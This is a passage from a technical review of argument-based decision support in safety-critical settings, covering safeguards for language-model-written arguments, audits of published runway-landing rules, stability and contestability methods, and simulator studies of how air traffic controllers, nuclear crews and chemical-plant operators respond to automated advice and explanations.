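*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes three safeguards for systems in which language models write arguments. A separate solver evaluates the arguments, so the conclusion can't come straight from the model. Each argument links to the text it came from, so people can spot invented evidence. If someone corrects an argument or a score, the solver recomputes the result.

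A recent grid prototype shows that separating the language model from the calculations helps. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a language model that chooses analysis tools for a simulated copy of the Greek transmission network. A separate layer checks each request and fills in every number from the grid calculations. The prototype uses the same division of labour, though it isn't an argumentation system. The layer's four safety rules held in all 1,416 runs of a benchmark with four language models. Without the layer, the calculations supported the numbers in only 39.2% of the main model's answers. The layer doesn't guarantee that a correctly calculated number answers the right question, and the main model completed only 93.7% of its tasks with it.

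None of the three safeguards reliably catches a false premise. The solver in the Three Mile Island program correctly derived advice to open a valve that was already open. Linking arguments to sources doesn't solve this either. During the real accident, an argument that the relief valve had closed could have accurately cited the status light on the control panel, even though the valve was still open.

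Omitted arguments are harder to notice, because there is nothing on the screen to check. The original argumentative language models allow only one argument for and one against each claim, so a second serious objection may be left out. ArgEval can prompt the language model with standard questions, such as whether any alternative is better for this patient. In otherwise identical versions using gpt-oss-20b, these questions raised agreement with the labels from 69% to 80% when the graph had one layer of arguments, but lowered it from 85% to 70% when it had two. The questions may still help engineers who review the arguments.

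Badly set scores can produce wrong advice even when every argument is reasonable, as with the radiotherapy doses. A link to a guideline can support an argument, but the guideline probably doesn't specify whether the argument's score should be 0.6 or 0.8. Recomputing the advice shows the effect of a different score, but someone first has to suspect that the current score is wrong. Under DF-QuAD, correcting a score may also have no effect if another argument on the same side already has full strength.

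Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether inspecting and correcting the arguments might take longer than deciding unaided. The answer probably depends on how often the language model is wrong. Writing from the Halden project, an international nuclear research programme, Bye (2026) notes in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that AI engineers may be satisfied with 94% correct answers, whereas nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. Bye suggests that plants might still use AI safely if they limit what it can affect and base the safety case on conventional systems. A language model could then draft or explain arguments, as long as the plant's protection didn't depend on the model being right.

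## Checking a justification before acting on it

Some of the arguments will be wrong, whether a person or a language model wrote them. Engineers can inspect the rules before anyone uses the system, the operator can inspect one justification before acting on it, and investigators can inspect both after something has gone wrong. These groups have very different amounts of time, so they can look for different faults. The times in the table are approximate.

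| What to check | Engineers, before use (weeks or months) | Operator, in the moment (seconds or minutes) | Investigators, afterwards (often months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Can the sensors support them, and what happens if one fails? | Is this reading right? | What did the system receive, and what was true? |
| Rules | Do they cover every case, including the exact limits? | Does this rule fit this case? | Which rules decided the outcome? |
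| Priorities between rules | Does the right hazard win each conflict? | Which argument won here? | Was the ranking reasonable at the time? |
| Missing arguments | What do procedures and past accidents mention that the rules omit? | Does the operator know something that the screen doesn't show? | What had nobody encoded? |

The operator is best placed to check a justification's premises. An air traffic controller can ask the pilot about fuel but has no time to study how rules interact while an aircraft is on approach, so engineers have to do most of that work in advance. The evidence on the methods below consists of proofs, computer experiments and worked examples, and doesn't show whether operators who use them find faults in justifications.

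### Auditing the runway rules

The eleven published landing rules are few enough to audit completely. The faults described below come from an independent reading of the rules by hand, not from Gómez and colleagues.

The rules distinguish four states of the wind (below 15 knots, exactly 15, above 15 and no reading), the same four for minutes of fuel, and whether the aircraft has a critical failure. This gives 32 combinations. With a critical failure, the recommendation is always to land. The other 16 combinations fit into a small table, because the software treats a flight with exactly 15 minutes of fuel, more than 15 or no fuel reading in the same way:

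| Wind | Less than 15 minutes of fuel | Any other fuel state |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15 knots | Perform | Perform |
| Exactly 15 knots | Perform | Unable to reach recommendation |
| Above 15 knots | Perform | Do not perform |
| No reading | Perform | Unable to reach recommendation |

A wind of exactly 15 knots counts as neither calm nor windy, so a working gauge can produce the same output as a broken one. This looks like a slip, because the paper's text describes a runway as calm whenever it isn't windy, but the rule for calm requires a wind below 15 knots. Changing "below 15" to "15 or below" would fix it.

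The fuel rules have the same gap at 15 minutes, which is harmless for now. But if an engineer changed the program to refuse a landing only when the flight is known to have enough fuel, a flight with exactly 15 minutes of fuel left and a windy runway would get no recommendation.

The left-hand column shows a more serious problem. An aircraft that is short of fuel gets "Perform" in any wind, however strong.

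A critical failure has the same effect through a strict rule, which specifies the flight and the time but sets no condition on the runway. At an airport with three runways, the software would recommend landing on all three, even if one were closed. As written, the rule doesn't require the landing place to be a runway.

The published example includes two such cases. At time 50, the aircraft has a critical failure, there is no wind reading, and the software recommends landing. At time 60, the failure continues and the wind is 100 knots, far above hurricane force. The software again recommends landing, but it also concludes that the runway is windy and that landing is forbidden.

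Gómez and colleagues say the result at time 60 occurs because the argument against clearance is weaker than the strict rule. But García and Simari's definitions rule out that argument entirely, because an argument must not contradict what follows from the facts by strict rules. The dialectical tree therefore contains one argument and no objections. A controller who inspected it would see nothing about the wind and would have to ask separately whether landing is forbidden.

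The advice may be right, since a pilot with an engine on fire may have to land in almost any conditions, but the controller should still be able to see the objection. Making the rule defeasible would bring the objection back, but the two arguments would block each other, and the software would return "Unable to reach recommendation" for an aircraft in serious trouble. A better design would have separate rules for whether the flight must land soon and whether this runway is usable.

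### Model checking

A table covers everything the landing rules can do because their output depends only on the current inputs. Most real systems change over time, and nobody could list all their possible histories by hand, so model checking automates the search. An engineer describes the system as a Kripke model, which is a set of states and the possible moves between them, and writes each requirement as a formula. The software then tests whether each formula holds in every state the system can reach.

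This check is for engineers to do before use, and it can cover many designs. Gario, Cimatti and colleagues (2016), in *Model Checking at Scale*, exhaustively analysed 1,620 possible designs for automated air traffic control that were relevant to NASA. They found problems that NASA's designers already knew about, as well as new ones.

The 2016 extension of the runway system combines model checking with arguments. Groza, in *Logic-based Models of Argument*, describes how it works for an unmanned aircraft:

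1. The model has four states: following the planned path, detecting an obstacle, turning left and turning right. After detecting another aircraft, the unmanned aircraft can turn right but not left, as the collision rule requires.
2. A new rule says that near an aerodrome, all turns must be to the left "unless told otherwise". The check fails, because the model allows right turns there.
3. Deleting the right turns would satisfy the new rule but leave the aircraft with no way to avoid a collision near an aerodrome.
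4. A defeasible logic program weighs arguments about how to repair the model. A repair can add or remove a move, add a state or change the conditions attached to a state.
5. The chosen repair adds one move, from detecting an obstacle to turning left, and makes right turns available only away from aerodromes.

These arguments, unlike the ones about landing, help to choose a repair that changes the model as little as possible, so that engineers don't have to rebuild it for every new regulation.

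One problem with the repaired model is that the formula it satisfies leaves out the rule's exception, "unless told otherwise". The aircraft therefore can't turn right near an aerodrome even if ground control orders it to, although the defeasible program has an argument for obeying such an order.

The second problem is worse, because two aircraft may both obey the rules and still collide. Suppose they meet head on at the edge of the aerodrome's airspace. The northbound one is outside, so it turns right, towards the east. The southbound one is inside, so it turns left, which is also east. Model checking can't reveal this risk here, because the model describes the movements of only one aircraft and represents the other only as a yes-or-no fact.

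### Which missing reading is worth fetching

An operator with time for one phone call needs to know which question to ask. The Dutch police face a similar choice when a fraud report is incomplete. In *Arguing with incomplete information*, Odekerken (2024) argues that experts must be able to understand and correct the advice of software that helps with such work, and that the software must be able to withhold advice when it has too little information.

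*Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information* (Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2025) defines two properties that help with checking a justification. The software starts with the known facts and a list of facts that could still become known. Each consistent way of adding some of these to the known facts is a possible future. One of the two properties is stability, which a conclusion has if its status is the same in every possible future. Further questions about a stable conclusion are therefore pointless.

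If the conclusion isn't stable, the software searches for sets of additional facts that would make it stable, with no unnecessary facts in any set. A missing fact is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets. For example, when a citizen reports that an order never arrived, the police system asks whether they paid, because if they didn't, they aren't a victim of fraud and no other answer can change that.

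The same idea works for the runway. The table assumes that the pilot has already ruled out a critical failure:

| Known | Missing | Advice now | Stable? | Reading worth fetching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind 3 knots | Fuel | Perform | Yes | None |
| Wind 30 knots | Fuel | Do not perform | No | Fuel |
| 60 minutes of fuel | Wind | Unable to reach recommendation | No | Wind |
| 12 minutes of fuel | Wind | Perform | Yes | None |

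The first two rows match times 10 and 20 in the published example. At time 20, a stability check would have shown that the controller should ask about fuel.

The last row shows a risk of relying on such a check. A controller would want to know whether the wind was 5 knots or 100, but these rules produce the same advice for an aircraft low on fuel in either case, so the check treats the wind as irrelevant. Stability depends on the rules, so a fault in the rules also affects the stability result.

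It also depends on the data format. The published failure data contain only "yes" or a missing value, so the program never receives confirmation that there is no failure. Without the assumption above, no advice against landing would be stable.

Several facts may be relevant at once. In one of Odekerken and colleagues' examples, an investigator suspects a web shop because its address resembles that of a popular shop. To settle that the shop is deceptive, the investigator must establish that no trustmark company has registered it and that either its address is a deliberate misspelling or its prices are unrealistically low. All three facts are relevant, but only the lack of registration is necessary in both cases. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) calls such a fact strongly relevant and defines the concept for a more abstract type of framework. An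 operator with time for only one enquiry should probably check a strongly relevant fact, unless it would take much longer to obtain than the others.

### How long the check takes

The number of possible futures grows quickly with the number of unknown facts. Twenty yes-or-no facts that might each turn out true, turn out false or stay unknown allow about 3.5 billion futures. Odekerken and colleagues proved that checking stability is coNP-complete, which means that a future that overturns the conclusion is easy to verify once found, but ruling out all such futures probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking relevance is harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete), because the software has to search for additions and also check that each one makes the conclusion stable.

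Typical cases are much easier than the worst case. On the police fraud rule set, which has 43 rules and 30 facts that the system can ask about, checking stability took about 0.1 seconds. Checking whether one fact was relevant took 0.2 seconds on average and 4.8 seconds at most. With preferences between rules added, the longest relevance check took 13.6 seconds.

On larger artificial rule sets without preferences, the software checked stability for 5,000 statements in about a second. With preferences, it solved only a third of the cases of that size within its limits on time and memory. Relevance became difficult to check at much smaller sizes, and with 150 statements the software solved only 13 of 75 cases within ten minutes.

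Checking relevance also takes longer when fewer facts are known, which is a drawback at the start of an emergency. For a large plant, engineers might have to split the rules into smaller groups or work out in advance which readings are relevant in common situations.

An older, approximate method avoids the exponential search. Everything it labels stable is stable, but it misses some stable conclusions. On the police data, it mislabelled 69 of 1,689 conclusions, or about 4%. These mistakes lead only to unnecessary questions, though those can still take up a busy operator's time. The exact method was just as fast on the police data and much faster on the largest artificial sets, so there now seems to be little reason to use the approximation.

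Odekerken and colleagues left strict rules out of their system, partly so that police staff could write and change rules themselves. Keeping strict rules consistent takes expert knowledge. The runway program has only one strict rule, the one that recommends landing in a 100-knot wind.

The method also treats every known fact as certain and considers only the addition of new ones. An operator can use it to check whether a new reading would change the advice, but not whether correcting an old one would. If the wind gauge reads 3 knots because it is frozen, the method still classifies the recommendation to land as stable.

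### What would have to change

An operator using a weighted argument graph can ask how much the numbers would have to change to reverse the advice. Yin and colleagues (2025) call this the contestability problem. The software is given a claim and a desired strength, and has to find new attack and support weights that produce that strength. A related problem is to change the starting scores instead.

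The overloaded power line gives a small example. Under the quadratic energy rule, the claim "relieve this line now" had a strength of 0.57, just below the threshold of 0.6. Reaching 0.6 requires the support to exceed the attack by 0.5. The overload contributes 0.8 and the forecast subtracts 0.4*w*, where *w* is the weight of its attack, so

0.8 − 0.4*w* ≥ 0.5, which gives *w* ≤ 0.75.

The original example had no weights, which is equivalent to setting them all to 1. An operator who thinks the forecast is only three-quarters as relevant to this line as the graph assumes should therefore relieve the line. Any one of the following changes would be enough:

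| Number to change | Current value | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the forecast's attack | 1 | 0.75 or less |
| Starting score of the forecast | 0.4 | 0.3 or less |
| Starting score of the overload | 0.8 | 0.9 or more |
| Starting score of the claim | 0.5 | 0.54 or more |

The last row is the most revealing because raising the claim's value from 0.5 to 0.54 would reverse the advice. The 0.5 was a neutral value that wasn't based on anything known about the line, so an operator who saw this would have good reason to treat the recommendation as a toss-up.

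Changing the weights can only produce strengths within a certain range. Yin and colleagues show how to find the highest and lowest, and prove that every strength in between is possible. For the power line, the range is about 0.43 to 0.70. If the threshold were 0.75, no change to the weights would lead the software to recommend relieving the line, and an operator who disagreed would have to dispute a score or add an argument.

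For larger graphs, Yin and colleagues use a step-by-step search. The software changes each weight slightly to measure how much the claim's strength changes. It then adjusts all the weights in proportion to their effects, keeping them between 0 and 1. It repeats this process until the claim is within 0.01 of the desired strength, and restarts from a different point if the search gets stuck. On random graphs with 10 to 100 arguments, the search always succeeded, in less than 1.5 seconds on average.

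But the search finds only one of many possible solutions, and it may not be the smallest change or the most plausible one. It might adjust dozens of weights slightly, which an operator can't assess in a hurry. A list of single changes, like the table above, is easier to judge because the operator considers only one factual question per row. Finding weights that give the desired result also isn't evidence that those weights are right.

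### Records for investigators

Investigators need to know what information the software had at the time. If the runway system saved its streams of readings and recommendations, investigators could rerun the rules and recover the full dialectical tree for any moment, because the same rules and readings always give the same result.

They would also need the version of the rules, the method of comparing arguments, and any facts or scores that operators had entered. If a language model wrote the arguments, the record should contain them, since the model might write different ones if run again. It should also include what was on the operator's screen, because the explanation shown there may have omitted part of the justification.

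The 2014 paper illustrates why investigators should work from saved data and not from a summary. The wind at time 30 is under 16 knots in its text but 40 knots in its list of readings. With 60 minutes of fuel, a wind under 16 knots could lead to any of three recommendations, depending on whether it was below 15, exactly 15, or between 15 and 16. Only the saved reading of 40 knots shows why the software advised against landing.

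The missing-value symbol also needs more detail, because an investigator would want to know which of two things it means. In the wind stream it means that a sensor failed to report, but in the failure stream it may mean that nothing was wrong.

With a complete record, investigators can run the same checks as everyone else, with more time. For time 20, they could ask why nobody had obtained the fuel state, which is a fairer question than why the controller followed the recommendation.

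### When the rules leave something out

An argument may lack objections only because nobody wrote rules that could produce them. At time 10, the wind is 3 knots, the argument for landing has no defeaters, and no fuel report could change the advice. All of this would still be true if a snowplough were parked on the runway, because no rule mentions obstructions. Yet this justification looks more convincing than the one at time 40, which has two objections and an answer to each.

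The software can detect some of the reasons an objection is absent. At time 20, a rule could have opposed the advice, but the fuel reading it needed was missing. At time 60, a strict rule kept the objection about the wind out of the tree. A display could report both, for example with the messages "fuel unknown, could change this advice" and "landing also forbidden because of wind".

The software can't warn anyone about the snowplough because it has no rule about snowploughs. Engineers can look for such gaps before the software is used by comparing its rules with accident reports and asking controllers to invent cases where the advice would be dangerous. The display could also list everything the rules take into account, which for this program is only wind, fuel and critical failures. A controller could read that list in a second or two and see that it doesn't include other traffic or the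 state of the runway.

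## What simulator studies with operators found

The simulator studies described here show how people react when a machine proposes something and reveals more or less of its reasoning. Much of the detail comes from air traffic control. The studies tested recommendations, displays and other kinds of explanation, not arguments for and against an action, so they don't show whether a controller would notice what is missing from a list of such arguments.

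### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

MUFASA, a European project, tested whether air traffic controllers accept advice more readily when it matches their own habits. Researchers recorded how 16 controllers resolved conflicts, in which aircraft are on course to pass too close together. They later gave the same controllers advisories that seemed to come from software, some of which were disguised replays of the controller's own solutions. Controllers accepted these replays more often than other advisories, agreed with them more and responded to them faster, but still rejected 25% of them. The researchers kept the amount of information on the display fixed, so the study couldn't show whether a better explanation would have helped.

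In a follow-up published in December 2015, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined three possible reasons: controllers might solve the same conflict differently on different days, they might distrust machines, or the display might not have made clear why the advice was sensible. The participants were fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. The test conflict involved two aircraft flying at the same altitude on tracks that crossed at right angles. In the first week, each controller solved it four times by hand, with other traffic scenarios in between so that they wouldn't recognise it. In the third week, they solved it again with advisories. Half the advisories followed the controller's own usual solution, and half followed a colleague's different but acceptable one. The researchers told everyone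 that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way.

The controllers' consistency depended on how it was defined. Seven always or mostly steered the aircraft they had chosen behind the other one, four steered it in front, and three did each equally often. But only three consistently chose the same aircraft and turned it to the right. Some also described their own habits inaccurately. Seven had consistently produced solutions in which aircraft A passed behind aircraft B, yet in the questionnaire nobody said they would prefer that, and four preferred the reverse.

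Inconsistency alone could produce a rejection rate like MUFASA's. Suppose a controller has two ways of solving a conflict, uses the favourite 85% of the time, and rejects any advisory that differs from what they would choose at that moment. The chance that a replay of one earlier solution differs from today's choice is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or 25.5%. This is only an illustration, since real controllers have more options and sometimes accept advice they wouldn't have chosen, but it shows that MUFASA's 25% rejection rate isn't by itself evidence of distrust. Some of the MUFASA replays were also averages of several earlier solutions rather than exact copies of one.

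The test of distrust was too small to support firm conclusions. Five experienced controllers received 20 advisories, some labelled as a controller's and others as automation's. They rejected only one. Two agreed that they had accepted advisories they disagreed with. In a separate questionnaire, participants rated the supposedly human solutions as somewhat safer and more like their own, although they were identical to those attributed to automation.

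The nine trainees tested two versions of the display. One showed which headings would lead to a conflict at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed this for every speed at once. The trainees found the fuller version more cluttered but much better for understanding the reasons behind a solution. They accepted 26 of 36 advisories overall, and the version of the display made no difference to acceptance. They accepted 14 of the 18 advisories based on their own solutions and 12 of the 18 based on a colleague's, a gap that could easily be chance. They therefore rejected 22% of their own solutions, close to the MUFASA figure.

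Westin and colleagues concluded that either inconsistency or a poor definition of each controller's usual solution could explain the original rejections. They also pointed out that neither display explained why the software had suggested one solution instead of another. Both displays showed the constraints, but controllers had to work out the reason themselves.

### Personal advice and fuller explanations

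A later project, MAHALO, varied the source of the advice and the amount of explanation. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports results for 32 of the 34 controllers recruited, leaving out two whose data contained errors. The 18 controllers in the Italian part of the study had an average of 21 years' experience, and the 14 in the Swedish part had an average of 17.

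The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they supervised software that handled routine traffic and advised a change of heading when it found a conflict. The advice came in three kinds:

- Personal advice followed the individual controller's own habits.
- Group advice came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions.
- Optimised advice ignored the controllers' habits and tried to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

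The explanations also had three levels. The lowest was a line showing the advised heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The highest added a short text that included the target separation, meaning the intended distance between the aircraft at their closest point. Each controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios, for a total of 18 runs.

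The level of explanation had no significant main effect on any measure, including acceptance, agreement, workload and response time. The kind of advice did matter, but not in a consistent direction:

| Part of the study | Separation sought by the optimised advice (nautical miles) | Which advice controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | 6.6 | Optimised over personal and group |
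| Italy, scenario B | 7.7 | No significant overall difference |
| Sweden, scenario A | 10.7 | Personal and optimised over group |
| Sweden, scenario B | 10.5 | Personal and group over optimised |

In scenario A, the Italian group preferred the optimised advice to advice based on their own habits, perhaps because the personal advice didn't match those habits closely. There was too little data to train a reliable model for each controller, so the researchers looked for patterns in each person's six attempts at a conflict, and most people had varied their solutions. The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came about 20 seconds into the scenario and aimed for a fairly tight separation, while in Sweden it came after more than 90 seconds and aimed for a much wider one.

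This difference in separation helps to explain the effect of the explanations. Westin and colleagues divided the controllers into two groups, according to whether their usual separation was close to the one the optimised advice aimed for or further from it. With the fullest explanation in Italian scenario B, the median change to the advised separation was 0 nautical miles in the closer group and 2.57 in the other. In Swedish scenario B, the medians were 1.05 and 3.24. As explanations became fuller, the closer group's responses generally stayed the same or improved, while the other group's generally became less favourable.

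The evidence for this pattern is suggestive but not strong. The researchers divided the controllers into two groups after noticing that their preferences clustered that way. Comparing the groups on seven measures, at three levels of explanation, in four scenarios gives 84 comparisons. The researchers list 11 as significant, when chance would produce about four. Ten of the 11 favour the closer group, and six of them occurred with the fullest explanation, which fits the proposed pattern. But the measures overlap, so the ten results are not separate confirmations.

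If the pattern is real, lower acceptance may mean that the explanation worked. Showing the separation figure lets controllers see at once when the result isn't what they wanted, instead of having to estimate it from the heading. Westin and colleagues therefore argue that explanations should help people decide whether advice suits the situation, and that better understanding need not raise agreement or acceptance. A designer who judged the three displays by acceptance alone might remove the separation figure, which lets controllers compare the advice with their own preference.

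The controllers' changes were not necessarily improvements. In Swedish scenario B, both groups reduced the separation. Cutting 3.24 nautical miles from 10.5 leaves about 7.3, still above the 5 that controllers usually have to maintain at cruising altitude. So these controllers were probably accepting less separation to shorten the route, not correcting dangerous advice.

The design also limited what can be concluded from controllers' acceptance of advisories. The Swedish version had a button for rejecting an advisory outright, but the Italian version did not, so controllers in Italy could only accept or modify the advice. In both countries, the simulation paused while controllers rated the advice, and each run contained a single conflict.

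MAHALO tested explanations in general, and its text gave the aim of the advice without comparing the advice to any alternative. Westin and colleagues suggest that future systems should explain why the proposed solution is better than the one the operator prefers. Such an explanation would be contrastive, like the naval aid's reasons for engaging one missile before another.

### A plain display against two explanations

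*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which fuller explanations were less popular than no explanation. The trial was part of the ARTIMATION project and involved 21 people in France. According to the body of the paper, they were 11 experts and 10 students, but the abstract gives 10 experts and 11 students. The experts were seven instructors and four former controllers now in research or training, so the trial provides little direct evidence about controllers still handling traffic every day.

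The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which generates many possible sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best ones, and repeatedly alters and combines them. It judged each set by the duration of any conflicts, the length of the paths and the number of instructions a controller would have to give. There were three ways of presenting the result:

- The plain display showed the recommended paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between aircraft.
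- The heat map added coloured areas showing which of the paths the algorithm had tried were safe and which led to conflicts.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the last solution that would still work if the controller waited.

Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one of the displays for up to a minute, drew the solution they would use, and answered questions. The table shows how well they thought they understood where the advice came from, on a scale from 1 to 5, and which display they preferred afterwards:

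| Measure | Plain display | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' understanding | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Students' understanding | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Experts who preferred it | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Students who preferred it | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The differences in the experts' understanding were not statistically significant. Participants overall rated the plain display significantly more acceptable than either explanation, mainly because of the experts' ratings. The students' ratings did not differ significantly between displays. Trust in the advice did not differ between displays in either group.

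The experts liked the plain display because it was easy to understand and let them decide faster. It also resembled tools they already used, and they had little training on the other two displays, so more practice might have changed their view. Some students preferred the heat map because it let them work out their own solution.

One of the experts' objections was that the algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft, whereas they sometimes spread changes over several flights to avoid penalising one too heavily. Neither explanation could address this. The heat map could show the safe paths the algorithm had found, but fairness between flights wasn't among the algorithm's criteria. An argument-based aid would also leave out fairness if nobody had written a rule about it, though a controller could then add the missing argument.

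The two groups also handled disagreement with the machine differently. Experts tended to use their own solution as the standard for judging the machine's, while students were more likely to give both equal weight and doubt themselves. The students' habit would be more dangerous if the machine was wrong, though the experts might reject a good suggestion. The trial can't show whether students accepted bad advice more often than experts rejected good advice, because it reports how people felt about the advice and not whether their final solutions were better.

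Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out when controllers have to decide quickly, and using them in training, planning and reviews after the event. This is a reasonable reading of the interviews, but participants also found advice unnecessary for conflicts between two aircraft and more useful for conflicts among three or more, which were the ones where the explanations took too long to study. A short explanation giving only the deciding reason might have worked better, but the trial didn't include one.

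### The same controllers, a different conclusion

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, were more favourable about the heat map, reporting that it reduced mental workload and made participants more willing to use the software. However, the paper uses ARTIMATION data, and its 21 participants have the same ages, sexes and occupations as those in the 2024 paper, so they are evidently the same people and this is not a second trial.

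The two papers report opposite results from the same two questions, which asked participants how much they wanted to keep using the tool and how much they liked its interface. Both papers combined the two ratings. In the 2024 paper, the plain display scored significantly higher than the heat map (p = 0.033). In the 2025 paper, the heat map scored significantly higher (p = 0.048), even though the experts preferred the plain display, according to the paper's summary of the interviews. The later analysis leaves out the storyboard and may use a different selection of runs, but it doesn't mention the conflict with the earlier result. Until someone reconciles the two results, neither is good evidence about what controllers would be willing to use.

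Cartocci and colleagues estimated workload from electrical activity recorded from the scalp. They divided the strength of one rhythm at the front of the head by the strength of another further back, a ratio that tends to rise with mental effort. The ratio was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), but the choice of display accounted for only about 1.6% of the total variation. A lower ratio could mean that the explanation made the decision easier or that people engaged with it less, and these would have opposite implications for safety. The researchers acknowledge that they have no measurements of speed, accuracy or errors, which could help distinguish the two.

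Their paper also describes a 2025 study by Fennedy, Hilburn and others, which found that controllers need explanations mainly when they have to document a decision or when the advice conflicts with their own judgement. Explanations of advice they already expected were often unnecessary and could add to their load. This is consistent with the complaints in the ARTIMATION interviews, since that software showed its explanation every time. It also supports the naval designers' choice to hold back most of the reasons until the operator objects.

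### Nuclear control rooms

In nuclear plants, the results depend on what the automation does. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a simulator of the whole plant. Transparency meant making the automation's responsibilities, activities and effects directly visible. The experiments tested displays in general, and none presented arguments.

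In the first two experiments, the displays showed what individual automatic components were doing. These included interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, and controllers, which keep a quantity such as pressure near a set value. The results appeared to confirm that transparency improves performance. In the third experiment, the automation carried out the steps of operating procedures itself and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the experiment found no such benefit.

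One possible reason is that the crew can use information about a component's state immediately. If an operator can see that an interlock is holding a valve shut, they won't waste time trying to open it. Following software as it works through a procedure takes continuous attention, and the crew may have little use for what they learn unless something goes wrong. But the third experiment changed both the automation and the kind of display, so it can't show which made the difference. An aid that only recommends actions falls between the two cases, because the crew still has to carry out the action.

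More information can also do harm. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, mention a 2009 simulator experiment in which displays of the automation's inner workings overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. They also reviewed tests of a widely used military model of transparency, which specifies what a software agent should reveal about itself. Performance and trust sometimes improved as the agent revealed more, but not consistently. Workload changed only slightly or only in some aspects, and people's awareness of the situation changed little or not at all. The results were hard to compare because research teams had interpreted the model differently.

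Skraaning and colleagues still warn against hiding automation, and their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its software automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor reported too steep an angle. Boeing left the software out of the flight crew manual because it assumed pilots would never need to deal with it. Before two fatal crashes, faulty sensors triggered the software, and the pilots had to fight a system they couldn't see. Operators may therefore need very little information about automation while it works and a great deal as soon as it fails, which makes it hard to choose one level of detail for both.

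Wider reviews are more positive about transparency. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* includes evidence that making component-level automation visible led to faster responses to minor and major upsets. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that realistic studies with experts, including Skraaning and Jamieson's, have generally supported transparency. It adds that the experts were often supervising automation and intervening when necessary, not judging one piece of advice at a time. The nuclear and air traffic results may therefore differ partly because the tasks differed. A meta-analysis cited in *Transparent systems, opaque results* found that transparency improved accuracy and speed but made people depend more on the automation.

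### A simulated chemical plant

The chemical plant trials mostly tested the effect of giving operators a recommendation, rather than of explaining one. They used the formaldehyde simulator and the aid that combines an influence diagram with reinforcement learning. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) divided 47 participants into two groups. Both groups had alarms and on-screen procedures, but one also had a suggestion box. It showed the likely cause of a fault, sometimes before any alarm, and a shortened procedure with an exact value for the control.

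Each participant worked through three faults in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. In the hardest, adjusting the cooling water didn't solve the problem, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague repaired the equipment on site. Abbas and colleagues report encouraging results for decision-making, perceived workload and situational awareness. Since the box supplied a diagnosis, instructions and a number together, we can't tell from the comparison how much the diagnosis contributed. It would have helped to include a group that saw the same instructions without the diagnosis.

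They also cite an earlier nuclear experiment with a similar aim, in which 32 graduate students used an aid that identified the right procedure for an abnormal event. The aid reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. This too is evidence that a useful recommendation helps, but not that any particular way of justifying it does.

A larger trial in the same chemical plant found little sign that people valued the AI's version of the procedures more. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, assigned 92 volunteers to four equal groups. The groups differed in whether their alarms had colour-coded priorities and whether their procedures came on paper, on screen or from the AI aid. The group with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated its procedures slightly higher on average than the other groups rated theirs. The researchers left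 the effects on performance for later analysis.

These trials and the earlier one by Mietkiewicz and colleagues share a simulator, a research project and several authors. Some participants may have taken part in more than one trial, so it would be unwise to count the results as three independent confirmations. The participants were also volunteers, not crews with years of experience at that plant.

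The chemical plant study has an advantage over the air traffic trials because its simulator shows what happens next. Abbas and colleagues recorded whether participants prevented an alarm, recovered after one or failed to recover. They also measured how far each person's control settings were from the AI's suggestions and treated a small distance as good performance, assuming the suggestions were optimal. Larger distances were associated with worse consequences, which supports the assumption on average. But a participant who found a better setting than the AI would have been scored as making an error.

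### What an acceptance rate can show

An acceptance rate combines two quantities that need to stay separate. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *R* the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts, and *W* the share of wrong ones that the operator accepts. The acceptance rate is then

*A* = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*W*.

Suppose two operators each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right:

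| Operator | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Acceptance rate | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0 |
| Second | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 40 |

The second operator accepts wrong advice too often and right advice too rarely, but both operators have the same acceptance rate. If a new explanation raised both rates to 90%, the first operator would start making mistakes, because all the additional acceptances would be of wrong advice, while the second could only improve. A researcher couldn't tell these cases apart without knowing which recommendations were right.

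Acceptance rates still show whether people will use an aid at all, and a change in acceptance between two displays shows that the display affected behaviour. The way people modify advice can be even more informative. In MAHALO, the size of the changes suggested that separation was a common source of disagreement, which gives designers something specific to adjust.

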